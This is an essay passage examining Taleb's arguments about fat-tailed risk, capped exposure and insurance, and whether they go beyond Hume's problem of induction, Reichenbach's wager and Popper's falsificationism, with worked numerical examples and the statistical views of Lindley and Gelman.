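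How much this helps depends on the exponent. The typical error of a maximum likelihood estimate is about the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses observed. With 100 losses beyond the threshold and a true exponent of 3, the estimate will usually fall between 2.4 and 3.6, and the average loss between 1.4*K* and 1.7*K*, which is precise enough for a risk manager to use. If the true exponent is 1.5, the estimate will usually fall between 1.2 and 1.8, and the average loss between about 2.3*K* and 6*K*.

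It is also hard to collect a hundred losses beyond a high threshold. In the paper enclosed with his testimony, Taleb tabulates large moves in 43 economic variables, including currencies, share indices and commodities. He had between 20 and 50 years of data for most of them. He measures each move in mean deviations, where one mean deviation is the average size of a move. The last column below comes from applying the formula for the average loss in reverse to his figures.

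| Falls worse than | Number of falls | Average fall | Exponent this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,415 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 95 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 11 | 38.8 | 2.1 |

If these falls followed a single power law, the exponent would be the same in every row. The tail may get fatter further out, or eleven falls may be too few to tell. A single day can dominate such data. Taleb raises each daily change in the price of silver to the fourth power, as statisticians do to measure how fat a tail is, and finds that a single day accounts for 94 percent of the total over 46 years. For the S&P 500 index of American shares, a single day accounts for 79 percent over 56 years. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the bell curve, the largest day would account for less than 1 percent.

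Past extremes are also little help in predicting future ones. Taleb added up each variable's moves beyond 7 percent in one year and compared the total with the next year's. He found no relation, although the average size of a move in one period did predict the average in the next.

### Which distribution?

In August 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted an economist who was surprised that markets had produced several events that should happen once in 10,000 years. Taleb points out in *The Fourth Quadrant* that the economist was too young to have observed such a frequency himself. He must have taken the figure from a theory, since by the rule of three he would have needed about 30,000 years without such an event to establish it from experience. The rarer the event, the more theory one needs to estimate its probability, and the fewer observations there are to test the theory.

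People see events and have to infer the distribution that produced them, which Taleb calls the inverse problem. Many distributions fit the same events but give different probabilities for larger ones. Data from calm periods are a poor guide to which distribution is right, because a fat-tailed market looks calmer on most days than a thin-tailed one. It has fewer moderately large moves and a few enormous ones. Under a normal distribution, a value lands more than one standard deviation above the average about 16 percent of the time. By Taleb's figures, market returns do so only 7 to 10 percent of the time.

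This leads to a regress. How much data a statistician needs depends on how fat the tails are, so to know whether he has enough, he must know what kind of distribution the data come from. Finding that out also takes data, and he must again ask whether he has enough. His sample will look sufficient if he assumes thin tails, and too small to prove him wrong if he assumes fat ones. More observations help only gradually, and the rarest events may not occur in his lifetime.

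He can escape the regress if he knows something about how the quantity arises. Anatomy rules out a person weighing fifty million pounds, so nobody needs to weigh a billion people to check. Losses in a financial market have no comparable limit short of the market's total value.

Taleb's solution is to assume the worst. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, he assigns every distribution he does not understand to Extremistan when making decisions. He gives the mathematical version in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), where he says that anyone unsure of a distribution that might be an unbounded power law should treat it as one, with the lowest exponent it might have.

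Suppose a risk manager is 90 percent sure that the exponent is 3 and gives a 10 percent chance to 1.5. The chance of a loss more than 100 times the smallest is 1 in a million if the exponent is 3 and 1 in 1,000 if it is 1.5. Averaging the two, weighted by his confidence in each, gives about 1 in 10,000, and 99 percent of that comes from the exponent he thinks unlikely. His doubts about the exponent do not cancel out, and for losses this large they matter more than his best guess.

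Anyone who took Taleb's rule literally, though, could never stop worrying. If there is any chance that the exponent is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and no finite record can eliminate that chance. Someone who follows the rule still has to decide which exponents to take seriously, which requires more than data.

Taleb sometimes overstates how little it takes to upset a calculation. He told the House committee that even with the right model, "the smallest imperfection in the rounding of a parameter" produces wildly different results. He added that small errors can make an event 12 standard deviations from the average seem close to a trillion times less likely than it is. With a normal distribution, the standard deviation has to be off by about 27 percent for that to happen, which is too much to come from rounding. His warning is still fair, because volatility can easily change by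 that much from one year to the next.

### The statisticians' replies

Taleb's book annoyed several statisticians, and *The American Statistician* published several articles about it in 2007. According to extracts in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and complained about his "ignorance of entire subfields of statistics".

Extreme value theory studies rare, large events. Its central result partly answers the regress. For a very wide range of distributions, the losses beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves with two adjustable numbers. An engineer estimating floods can therefore ignore the ordinary years and fit a curve from this family to the extreme ones, without having to choose among all possible distributions.

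Taleb answers in a footnote to the enclosed paper that this "does not solve much of the problem", because one of the two numbers is in effect the tail exponent, which is subject to all the errors described above. He adds that the theory works better on computers than in the real world and failed completely in the crisis of 2008. He is right about the exponent, and the theorem also gives no rule for how high the threshold must be. But the theory considerably narrows the choice of distributions and lets an engineer report how uncertain his estimate is. That makes it more useful than Taleb suggests, especially for floods, because rivers change more slowly than markets.

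Another reply is to pool evidence. In a multilevel model, a statistician analyses many related groups together and uses the data to determine how much each group's estimate should draw on the others. If the seller had records from 40 similar markets, each with 1,000 quiet days, he would have 40,000 market-days without a crash. The rule of three would then put the daily chance of a crash below 1 in 13,000, well under his break-even rate. This works if the markets crash independently. In October 1987 stock markets fell together around the world, and for crashes of that kind 40 markets provide little more evidence than one. Multilevel models are more convincing for surgeons, since a death in one hospital does not usually cause deaths in another.

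Another reviewer, Lund, discusses Taleb's example of a Las Vegas casino whose worst losses had nothing to do with gambling. One followed the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund asks what the casino is modelling and what its data represent. A model of roulette can leave out kidnappings without being wrong, but a manager who uses it to decide how much cash the casino needs has made a mistake, even if every probability in it is correct.

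Taleb replied in the same journal that the book criticizes statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. With that restriction, his claim about probability holds up well. People often cannot estimate the chance of a rare event closely enough to act on it when their break-even probability is very low, the process may be changing, and they know little about what drives it. But he goes too far when he says such probabilities cannot be computed at all.

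### The size of a war and the size of a stake

Taleb insists in *The Fourth Quadrant* that someone who correctly predicts a war still can't say roughly how bad it will be. He says a war that kills more than 5 million people should be expected to kill around 10 million or more, and one that kills more than 500 million should be expected to kill a billion. He also says that even when companies correctly predicted that a drug would succeed, they underestimated its sales by up to 22 times. On this evidence, the size of a rare event is at least as hard to know as its probability.

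He can hold both views because "impact" may mean the size of the event or its effect on a particular person. Taleb (2012), in *Why We Don’t Know What We Talk About*, separates the two by writing *X* for the event and *F*(*X*) for a person's exposure to it. If *X* is unemployment in Senegal, one function gives its effect on the International Monetary Fund's finances and another gives its effect on the reader's grandmother, which he assumes is minimal. He says that nobody can control *X*, but people have some control over *F*(*X*), and sometimes a great deal.

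He also tells of a ski resort owner in Lebanon who was short of snow and left $100 at a shrine of the Virgin Mary. So much snow fell that avalanches trapped people in their cars and the resort had to close. The owner said he should have given only $25.

The grandmother's exposure is easy to know because it is almost zero. A contract can make a large exposure knowable too. An investor insured against any loss above 3*K* knows that he can lose at most 3*K*, provided that the insurer pays. With the cap, the average amount he bears when a loss exceeds *K* also depends much less on the tail exponent, which he does not know.

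| Tail exponent | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with a cap at 3*K* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5*K* | 1.44*K* |
| 2 | 2*K* | 1.67*K* |
| 1.5 | 3*K* | 1.85*K* |
| 1.1 | 11*K* | 2.04*K* |

An investor who cannot tell an exponent of 3 from one of 1.1 may be wrong about his average loss by a factor of seven without the cap, but by a factor of 1.4 with it. Taleb says in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* that clipping exposures in this way makes "the computation problem go away". That is true of the largest losses, but the investor still has to estimate how often losses pass *K*. He has more data for that estimate because moderate losses are more common than extreme ones.

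The market can fall as far as before, and he is no better at predicting how far. He has replaced a question about the market, which he could not answer, with one about his contract. Taleb's claim is right in this sense, and it applies to other decisions in which someone can fix the stake in advance. A buyer of lottery tickets knows what he can lose, and so does a company that tries a new product in only one town. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb says that people without a reliable estimate should stay at home unless their losses are limited.

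### Losses without a cap

Many people cannot fix their stake. Taleb's examples of *F*(*X*) include the body's response to arsenic, coffee or aspirin. No contract states what a dose of arsenic does. People learned it by watching what happened to those who swallowed some, and they have to learn what a new drug does in the same way. The person eating the unfamiliar plant may also have no more idea of how ill it could make him than of how likely it is to be poisonous.

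Loans are another problem for the claim. Taleb told the House committee that a bank's results are even less predictable than the economic variables they depend on, and that a loan's payoff is harder to predict than the health of the borrowing company. In these cases *F*(*X*) is harder to know than *X* because *F* is curved, so a small error about the company can be the difference between full repayment and almost none.

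Physical barriers cap losses only up to a point. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb considers someone who builds a levee to the height of the worst flood on record. That flood was worse than any before it, so a builder who had used the same method earlier would have built too low. If floods are independent and equally likely in every year, the chance that the next hundred years bring a worse flood than the past hundred is one half. The levee prevents damage from every flood it can hold back, but it does not cap the loss from a flood that goes over the top. If people built more houses behind the levee because they trusted it, that loss will be larger than it would have been without the levee.

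Caps on individual losses can also do little to limit the total. An insurance company may cap what it pays on each house, but as Taleb notes in the enclosed paper, the maximum loss across many capped claims can be so large that it hardly differs from an uncapped one. A company with 100,000 policies of up to $300,000 each could in principle owe $30 billion. Although each homeowner knows his own position exactly, the insurer must still estimate the size of the event, because it has to know how many of the houses one earthquake could destroy.

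No contract limits what a country can lose in a war. The only certain limit on deaths is the number of people alive, and it makes surprisingly little difference. If wars that kill more than 5 million people followed a power law with an exponent of 1.1, they would kill 55 million on average. Limiting the deaths to a world population of 8 billion lowers the average to about 31 million. An investor abroad can sell his shares in the country's companies and know that he has nothing more to lose from them. The country's inhabitants would have to estimate how bad the war could get, and Taleb says nobody can do that.

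## Does attending to exposure escape Hume's problem?

A trader whose loss is capped seems not to need an answer to Hume. Once the insurance seller has bought his cap, a crash costs him 500 however far the market falls, so he doesn't have to decide whether tomorrow will resemble the last 1,000 days. In his interview with Sandis, Taleb says that someone who doesn't firmly believe he is in Extremistan may still act as if he were, if an event there could do him too much harm. A footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds* recommends focusing on robustness to errors rather than on better predictions.

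Hume's own distinction strengthens the case. In section 4 of the *Enquiry*, he divides all reasoning into demonstrative reasoning, which concerns relations of ideas, as in arithmetic, and what he calls moral reasoning, which concerns matters of fact. The problem of induction arises only for matters of fact. Let *x* be the amount the seller owes his customers after a crash. With the cap, his own loss is the smaller of *x* and 500, so it is at most 500 for every possible *x*. This claim covers all crashes, including future ones. No number of observed crashes could establish it, yet the seller can prove it without having seen any. By changing his exposure, he appears to have replaced a matter of fact with arithmetic.

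The proof is valid, but it is about a formula. Whether the formula will describe the seller's bank balance after a crash is a matter of fact.

### What a cap assumes

The seller first has to assume that the larger insurer will pay. He has 800 when the market crashes on day 1,001. He then loses 500 if the insurer pays and 5,000 if it does not, so over many such crashes he comes out ahead only if it pays more than 93 percent of the time. A company that charges 0.2 a day for this cover may not be that reliable, especially if all its customers claim on the same day.

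If the insurer refuses to pay, the seller needs a court that will enforce the contract and a government that will not override it. After a bad enough crash, a parliament could suspend all such claims to keep the insurers in business.

He also assumes that he has thought of every way he could lose. His policy covers a market crash, but not an employee who steals the premiums or the failure of the bank that holds his 800. *On the Plumage of Birds* gives a military example. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion. It limited the damage only from an attack along that route, and Hitler went around it. Taleb says that the French had been excellent students of history but had learned from it with too much precision.

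Finally, protection has to stay affordable. The seller buys it by the day, so he has capped only today's loss. At a rate of one crash in 1,001 days, he will again lose money on average if the price rises from 0.2 to more than 0.5 a day. Insurers are most likely to raise prices just after a crash, when he will most want protection.

People who limit their losses without a contract also rely on assumptions about the future. Someone who refuses the unfamiliar plant and eats bread instead expects the bread to nourish him, but, as Hume says, this does not follow from earlier loaves having done so.

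Hume's argument applies to each of the seller's assumptions. Hume could conceive, without contradiction, of something that looks like snow but tastes of salt. An insurer that collects premiums for 1,000 days and then closes its office is much easier to imagine. A judge who rejects a valid claim, a loss that nobody listed, and a price that triples overnight involve no contradiction either. So the seller cannot prove by logic that these things will not happen.

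He might answer that the insurer has paid every claim for forty years, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. The signed policy does not help him, since the signing is also a past event. Hume adds that a thing's hidden nature sometimes changes while its appearance stays the same, so an insurer could become insolvent without any outward sign.

The seller could buy a second policy from another company in case the insurer fails. If each company fails in 10 percent of crashes and the failures are independent, both will fail in only 1 percent, but if the same crashes ruin both companies, the second policy is useless. He can find out which is the case only by studying how such companies have failed in the past.

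Without induction, the seller could not say that buying the cap was the cautious choice. In section 12 of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that if we reason without experience, anything may appear able to produce anything, and the fall of a pebble might, as far as we know, put out the sun. In that case, buying insurance might equally well cause a crash. The seller knows only from experience that the cap makes his ruin less likely. A thorough sceptic about induction therefore has no reason to follow Taleb's advice or to reject it.

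### What Sandis asked

Sandis makes a similar point in his interview with Taleb. Logically, he says, a domain can switch between Mediocristan and Extremistan in a split second. For example, there might be no bestsellers at all next year. Taleb's advice on which situations to seek and which to avoid ignores this possibility, rightly in Sandis's view. But in that case, Sandis says, Taleb avoids being the turkey by learning from past irregularities, and has to treat facts about the past as grounds for decisions. Sandis asks whether Taleb's scepticism is really about induction, or whether it is itself "grounded on inference based on past irregularities".

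Sandis does not mean this as an accusation. He says that on one reading of Hume, induction is justified because all we can mean by causation is past regularity that leads us to expect more of the same. He adds that Wittgenstein later said such regularity is simply what we call a ground for behaving in a certain way. If so, justified belief does not require logical certainty.

Taleb does not say whether attending to exposure escapes Hume's problem. He says that total scepticism is unworkable, and gives the example of Pyrrho of Elis, who supposedly doubted the existence of obstacles and walked into them. Taleb remarks that such people do not survive long. He prefers Sextus Empiricus, who accepted what he called commemorative signs, such as a scar as the sign of a wound, and who would have avoided stepping off a cliff. Taleb then claims that fat tails can pass for thin ones but not the reverse,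 and from there turns to Popper.

This concedes most of what Sandis suggested. A scar is a sign of a wound only to someone who has learned that wounds leave scars. Sextus has reason to avoid the cliff only if he expects falls to keep injuring people. Both are inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, and Taleb presents them as good sense.

Taleb's more distinctive advice also rests on such inferences. He tells Sandis that the next large surprise will not resemble the one people have in mind, which is a generalization about surprises. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, he makes two claims that he could not have derived from logic: that his idea is "based on the structure of randomness in empirical reality", and that the future will become less and less predictable.

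Sandis also asked whether Taleb is concerned with impact only in relation to probability. Taleb did not answer, but he had said earlier in the interview that likelihood of truth is rarely usable. His concession makes that claim harder to maintain, because someone who learns from past irregularities learns roughly how often they happen as well as how much harm they do.

Taleb could fairly say that he never set out to answer Hume. *On the Plumage of Birds* attacks "sterile skepticism", meaning the kind we can do nothing about. A trader can reasonably set such doubts aside, but that does not let him escape them.

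### Hume outside the study

Taleb complains that Hume did the same thing with less excuse when he came to think the problem ridiculous and left it in the "philosophical cabinet".

Section 12 offers some support for this. Hume says that action and everyday occupations defeat the excessive scepticism he associates with Pyrrho. He adds that if everyone lived by it consistently, they would stop acting and die. He pictures the sceptic waking from his dream, joining in the laughter at himself and confessing that his objections are "mere amusement".

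But ignoring a doubt does not answer it, and Hume knew this. In section 4 he imagines a critic who says that Hume's conduct refutes his doubts. He replies that the critic has misunderstood the question. As an agent he is "quite satisfied", but as a philosopher he wants to know what the inference rests on, and he calls the matter important.

In section 5 of the *Enquiry*, *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume explains how people act without an answer. Someone who studies one circle can draw the same conclusions as if he had studied every circle in the universe. But nobody who has seen only one body move after a push could infer that every other body will do the same. People draw that conclusion after a thousand cases, although none differs from the first. Reason has as much to go on after one case as after a thousand, so Hume concludes that custom, or habit, produces the expectation.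 He calls custom "the great guide of human life" and says that without it we would never know how to fit means to ends, and all action would stop.

On Hume's account, fitting means to ends depends on custom, so the seller relies on custom when he buys insurance to cap his losses, just as the turkey does when it expects to be fed.

Hume's theory also explains the turkey's mistake, since 1,000 feedings create a strong expectation whether or not the farmer means to continue. Hume admits in section 12 that custom, like other instincts, may be "fallacious and deceitful". He is more hopeful in section 5, where he thinks nature was wise to leave such inferences to an instinct, because reason is slow, hardly appears in infancy and often goes wrong. Taleb trusts the instinct much less. He says in *On the Plumage of Birds* that our intuitions suit an environment with simpler causes and slower information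 than ours. He may be right about financial markets, but his evidence is the mistakes people have made in them so far.

Hume did apply his scepticism to practical life. He writes in section 12 that a degree of doubt, caution and modesty should accompany a just reasoner "in all kinds of scrutiny and decision". In a long footnote to section 5, he also discusses a way of limiting exposure. He says the histories of Tiberius and Nero make us dread a similar tyranny if our monarchs were free of the restraints of laws and senates. Such restraints limit the harm a bad ruler can do without anyone having to predict which rulers will be bad. Some writers defend them by arguing that human frailty makes it unsafe to trust anyone with unlimited authority. Hume replies that this maxim, too, ultimately rests on observation and experience. Sandis suggests something very close to this about Taleb.

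Taleb's complaint is therefore unfair as he states it, but he does add something to Hume, who recommends caution in every decision without saying that it should grow with the stakes. Hume also advises people to confine their enquiries to daily practice and experience, and to avoid remote subjects such as the origin of worlds. The turkey's breakfast and a bank's loans are both matters of daily experience, so a banker could follow Hume's advice and still lend too much to South America.

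### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, defended induction without claiming that it will work. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he compares someone who uses induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. The doctor can recommend operating without predicting that the patient will live.

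Reichenbach's rule is to measure how often something has happened so far and posit that its frequency will stay close to that value. By "posit" he meant something like a bet. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who stakes money on a horse does not claim that it will win, but he acts as though it will. If a coin lands heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, the frequency of heads is 1 after two flips, 1/2 after four, 3/8 after eight and 4/9 after nine, and someone following the rule changes his posit to match.

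Let *fₙ* be the frequency after *n* observations. The frequencies have a limit *p* if, for any margin δ, however small, every *fₙ* after some point lies within δ of *p*. So if a limit exists, someone who keeps following the rule must eventually come within δ of it and stay there, although he may never know that he has. If there is no limit, no one can find one, not even a fortune-teller. And if her predictions came true in a stable proportion of cases, he could find that proportion by counting her successes.

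| | A stable frequency exists | No stable frequency exists |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the inductive rule | Certain to find it eventually | Fails |
| Use some other method | May or may not find it | Fails |

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The inductive rule dominates any method that could miss a limiting frequency that exists. This is a dominance argument because every entry in the table follows from definitions, without probabilities. The argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids the circularity Hume described. It does assume that the only aim is to find a limiting frequency, and that how long this takes doesn't matter.

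Many critics think that reaching the right answer late does great harm, and they quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that "in the long run we are all dead". For example, if the farmer feeds the turkey for 1,000 days and never again, the frequency of feeding has a limit of 0. The inductive rule estimates that limit as 1 on day 1,000 and comes within 0.05 of the right answer on day 20,000, after almost 55 years, when the turkey has been dead for about 52 years.

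Clark Glymour replies, as the encyclopedia reports, that a method that works in the short run must also work in the long run, so long-run success is a minimum requirement. Franz Huber compares it to logical consistency, which is necessary for all of a person's beliefs to be true but does not guarantee that they are. These replies show that long-run success is worth having, but they give the turkey no reason to rely on the rule on day 1,000.

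Another objection is that infinitely many other rules also reach the limit. Any rule that adds a correction to the observed frequency reaches it, as long as the correction shrinks to zero. For instance, someone could posit that the farmer will never feed the turkey, keep to this for the first million days whatever he sees, and then switch to the observed frequency. In the long run, he would do as well as Reichenbach. Reichenbach's argument therefore gives no more support to expecting food on day 1,001 than to expecting slaughter.

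Reichenbach knew of this difficulty and chose his own rule because it was simpler to handle, without claiming that this made it more likely to be right. Huber thinks the choice does not matter because the rules serve the same end, just as different systems of deductive logic justify the same inferences. The comparison is not very convincing, because the systems of logic agree about every inference, while the inductive rules can disagree about tomorrow for as long as people exist.

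Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, says that Reichenbach believed he had solved Hume's problem but did not persuade most other philosophers. Most who addressed the problem thought it was not a real one. Peter Strawson, for example, held that induction is rational by definition, whether or not it will succeed. Salmon disagreed and thought the problem genuine and profoundly important.

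Bertrand Russell also criticized Reichenbach's argument in a 1948 book, and Reichenbach replied by letter the next year. Shaffer traces their dispute to different views about metaphysics. Reichenbach thought Russell based induction on general principles about the world that nobody could learn from experience, and he objected to this. Reichenbach's standard of success has lasted better than his solution. Kelly (1991) says in *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* that this standard inspired learning theory, which combines it with results from logic and the theory of computation.

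### Paying for protection

A cap saves its buyer if the crash comes, but if it does not, he has lost the premiums. A similar argument therefore fails for him, because it would require that he lose nothing when there is no crash. The table gives the seller's results after 1,001 days, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| | No crash | Crash on day 1,001, and the insurer pays | Crash on day 1,001, and the insurer does not pay |
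|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cap | +1,001 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| With the cap | +801 | +300 | −4,200 |

The cap is better in only one of the three cases, so it does not dominate going without one. It would dominate only if it were free. In Reichenbach's table, when induction fails, every other method fails too, so someone who chooses induction gives up nothing. But when no crash comes, the seller who bought the cap is 200 poorer than he would have been without it.

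That may be a good price. If the crash comes on day 1,001, the cap is better on average than no cap as long as the insurer pays in more than about 4 percent of such crashes. But the seller also has to consider how often crashes come, which requires the generalization about the market that he hoped to avoid. If he has no probability for a crash, he needs another rule for choosing, which the table does not provide.

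Taleb's story in *On the Plumage of Birds* makes protection look more clearly right than it usually is. A legislator passes a law, effective September 10, 2001, that requires locked, bulletproof doors in every cockpit. Taleb says that it would certainly have prevented the next day's attacks. The doors are expensive for the airlines and complicate their staff's work, the public sees no benefit, and the voters may well throw the legislator out. Readers are indignant on his behalf because they know about the attacks. Other legislators might impose equally expensive measures against attacks that nobody was planning, and the voters would have better reason to throw them out. Voters cannot tell from the absence of an attack alone which kind of legislator they have. Taleb also admits that if the precautions had prevented these attacks, something else might have happened instead.

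So attending to exposure does not solve Hume's problem, and it avoids the problem for only one generalization at a time. The seller with a cap can know his largest loss without settling whether the market will stay quiet, but he must rely on his insurer, the courts, his list of dangers and the price of cover. If he is right about those things and wrong about the market, he loses 500 instead of 5,000.

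This is a good exchange when the seller has better evidence about the insurer than about the market. Someone who insures a house against fire usually has such evidence, because companies settle many fire claims every year and most fires are unrelated. Judging that evidence to be better already relies on induction, but solving Hume's problem would not show the seller whether he has it. A proof that the future resembles the past would support his trust in a quiet market as much as his trust in a reliable insurer. He would still have to ask whether the insurer had ever paid out after a crash, because an insurer that has only collected premiums for 1,000 quiet days has no better record than the market.

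## Does it go beyond Popper?

Taleb told Sandis that Popper improved on Hume but "did not go all the way". It is hard to say how much further Taleb goes, because he uses two asymmetries and often moves from one to the other without saying so. One is Popper's logical asymmetry between refuting a generalization and proving it. The other is practical, since an error in one direction can do far more harm than an error in the other.

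### Two asymmetries

Suppose a traveller must decide whether to rely on a bus being on time. One bus has been punctual for ten years, and another runs on a route that opened yesterday. He may be going to the shops, where a delay wouldn't matter, or to the airport, where a delay would make him miss his flight.

| | Going to the shops | Catching a flight |
|---|---|---|
| **Punctual for ten years** | Take it | Take it only if a delay is unlikely enough |
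| **Route opened yesterday** | Take it | Take an earlier bus |

Popper's asymmetry holds in all four cells, because a single late arrival refutes the claim that the bus is always on time. Taleb's asymmetry holds only in the right-hand column. The traveller can reduce his loss by leaving an hour early without learning anything about the bus, and waiting for more evidence about the new route would not reduce the loss from a missed flight.

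A person can even be right to bet against a well-supported belief. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* retells a scene from Taleb's earlier book *Fooled by Randomness*, in which a trader says that the market is much more likely to rise than to fall, but has bet on a fall. If the market has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10, its average change is −2.3, so the trader is right to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely.

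Popper had his own example of a well-tested belief that failed. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he points out that "bread nourishes", one of Hume's favourite generalizations, was refuted when people in a French village died of ergot poisoning after eating their daily bread. For Popper's purposes, harmless bread that nourished nobody would have refuted the generalization just as well, whereas the deaths matter to Taleb's argument.

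### How fat tails pass for thin ones

Taleb connects the two asymmetries through fat tails. He compares a fat-tailed distribution to a criminal, who can pass for an honest person more easily than an honest person can pass for a criminal. If a machine has printed the number 5 every day for a year, we can't conclude that it always prints 5, but a 6 tomorrow would show that it doesn't.

Taleb then applies this reasoning to whole classes of distributions. A quiet market may have thin or fat tails, but he says that a move of 20 standard deviations rules out thin ones. On August 12, 2019, the Argentine stock market fell by more than a third, and anyone estimating its tail had to make the estimate much fatter overnight. Only a very long run of quiet days could justify an equally large revision in the other direction. He presents this as an extension of Popper's method and uses it to support his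 default of assuming fat tails when in doubt.

Popper's logic supports inferring fat tails from an extreme day, but not assuming them by default. The claim that a market has thin tails rules out very large moves, so one extreme day counts heavily against it, whereas the claim that it has fat tails rules out almost nothing, since a large move could still come after any quiet period. Popper wanted scientists to propose conjectures that rule out a great deal, because those are the easiest to refute. A scientist who followed him would start by assuming thin tails and look for an extreme day that refuted the assumption.

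The default therefore depends on the practical asymmetry. An insurance seller who wrongly assumes fat tails wastes his premiums, while one who wrongly assumes thin tails may lose his business. When caution costs more than it saves, the default is a bad one. A manufacturer who treated passengers' weights as fat-tailed would have to build lifts for people weighing several tons, and he would sell very few of them. (Taleb would exempt body weight, because we know enough about it.)

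Taleb also departs from Popper in how he treats confirming cases. He says that asking how many white swans one must count corresponds to asking how much data one needs for an acceptable error. By his figures, an average that takes 30 observations to stabilize under a normal distribution takes 567 under a fat-tailed one with an exponent of 1.5, and about 575,000 with an exponent of 1.25. Popper denied that any number of white swans makes it probable that all swans are white, whereas Taleb lets the evidence accumulate, though extremely slowly when the tails are fat. He admits that this does not fully solve the problem of induction.

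His application of the asymmetry to war goes too far. In a dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he says that a decade with fewer war deaths doesn't show that violence has dropped, but that a single observation may be enough for a scientific claim that it has risen. The first claim is sound if war deaths are fat-tailed, but *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012) explains why the second does not follow. When an average is far from a theory's prediction, a researcher who expects thin tails should conclude that the theory has the wrong distribution. If the tails are fat, the researcher should instead suspect that one exceptional case explains the average and that the rest follow the original distribution. A war that kills fifty million people is strong evidence against thin tails, but it doesn't show that the world has become more violent, because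 such wars may have been possible all along.

### Can an observation refute a probability?

Strictly speaking, no observation refutes even the hypothesis that tails are thin. A normal distribution gives some probability to a move of any size, so a fall of 20 standard deviations is consistent with it. A black swan, by contrast, refutes the claim that all swans are white. Popper's tests rely on the rule that a hypothesis is false if it implies something false. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, call this rule "plainly inadequate for statistical hypotheses". When Taleb says that an extreme move rules out thin tails, he can only mean that it makes them very improbable.

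How improbable an observation makes a theory depends on what else could explain the observation. Taleb advises checking whether an extreme value is what traders call a "bad print", a clerical error or computer glitch. Suppose an analyst is 99.9 percent sure that a market's daily changes follow a normal distribution. He gives the remaining 0.1 percent to a fat-tailed distribution in which a fall of more than 10 standard deviations happens once in 10,000 days. Under the normal distribution, such a fall would happen about once in 10²³ days. If he finds such a fall in his records and trusts the records completely, he should be practically certain that the tails are fat.

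Suppose that one record in a million contains a misplaced decimal point that looks like a fall of this size. A normal market with a typing error is then about ten times as likely as a fat-tailed market. If such errors affect only one record in a billion, the fat-tailed market is about a hundred times as likely as the error. The analyst needs to check the price in another source, which will usually show whether the record is wrong.

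Sandis raised the general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis. A theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, for example that the records are accurate, so when a prediction fails, the theory's supporters can always blame those assumptions instead of the theory. Sandis asked whether economists could use this to excuse their failed forecasts. Taleb replied by citing his inverse problem. He said there is still an art to choosing cautiously among the theories that fit the data, but he did not say how to do it.

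The analyst's calculation is Bayesian, and the British statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) argues in *The philosophy of statistics* that all scientific reasoning should be. On his view, scientists express their opinions as probabilities and update them after experiments, so they don't need a separate act of refutation. He says that even a test depends on the alternatives to the hypothesis being tested. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely improbable if the coin is fair, but nobody rejects the fair coin for that reason. A run of 1,000 heads is suspicious because a two-headed coin would explain it much better.

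Lindley also considers what to do when data clash badly with expectations. The scientist may notice a possibility he had overlooked and add it to his list. It may also be that something astonishing has happened, as it should occasionally, or that his probabilities were too narrow. In the last case, he can often replace the normal distribution with one that has longer tails. Using a longer-tailed distribution is close to Taleb's default, although Lindley reviewed *The Black Swan* unfavourably.

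Andrew Gelman, an American statistician, usually agrees with Lindley about statistical practice, but in a blog post, *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan*, he says he disagrees with Lindley "100%" about Popper. Gelman thinks it is pointless to compute the probability that a model is true, because the model is never true in any field he has worked in. Statisticians can still find out where it fails, which he considers a kind of falsification.

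In one of Gelman's studies of American elections, the model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on votes everywhere. When he and his colleagues plotted the model's curves against survey averages, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They had rejected the original model before they had a better one to compare it with. Gelman and Shalizi say that physicists were in the same position around 1900, when they knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems but had neither relativity nor quantum mechanics to replace it.

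The same kind of check works on a market. An analyst fits a normal distribution to 1,000 days of price changes, uses it to simulate many records of the same length, and compares the worst day in each with the worst day in the real record. The worst fall in a typical simulation is a little over 3 standard deviations, and only about one in 3,500 simulations contains a fall of more than 5. If the real record contains a fall of 10 standard deviations, the model is badly wrong about large falls.

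A record without a crash passes this check, but that proves little. Gelman and Shalizi use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is a test that would probably have found the error if it was there. A market that crashes about once in 1,001 days can easily go 1,000 days without a crash, as it did for the surviving insurance sellers, so checking a crash-free record is not a very severe test. This is a more exact reason to distrust the turkey's 1,000 mornings than Popper's logic gives.

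Gelman has the better account of surprises, since an analyst cannot assign a probability to an explanation that has not occurred to him. Lindley answers that the analyst can always add a new hypothesis later, but the analyst has to see the old ones fail in some way before he knows to look for it. Lindley has the better account of decisions. A trader who has rejected his model still has to decide whether to sell insurance tomorrow, and he cannot get probabilities for that decision from the rejection alone.

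Gelman considers consequences when he chooses what to test. He and Shalizi say that an analyst with enough data could reject any model now used in social science, so showing that a model is false is no achievement. They recommend looking for errors that would undermine the particular conclusions someone wants to draw. For example, a trader who may be unharmed by a model's small errors on ordinary days can be ruined by its error on the worst day.

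### What Popper advised people to act on

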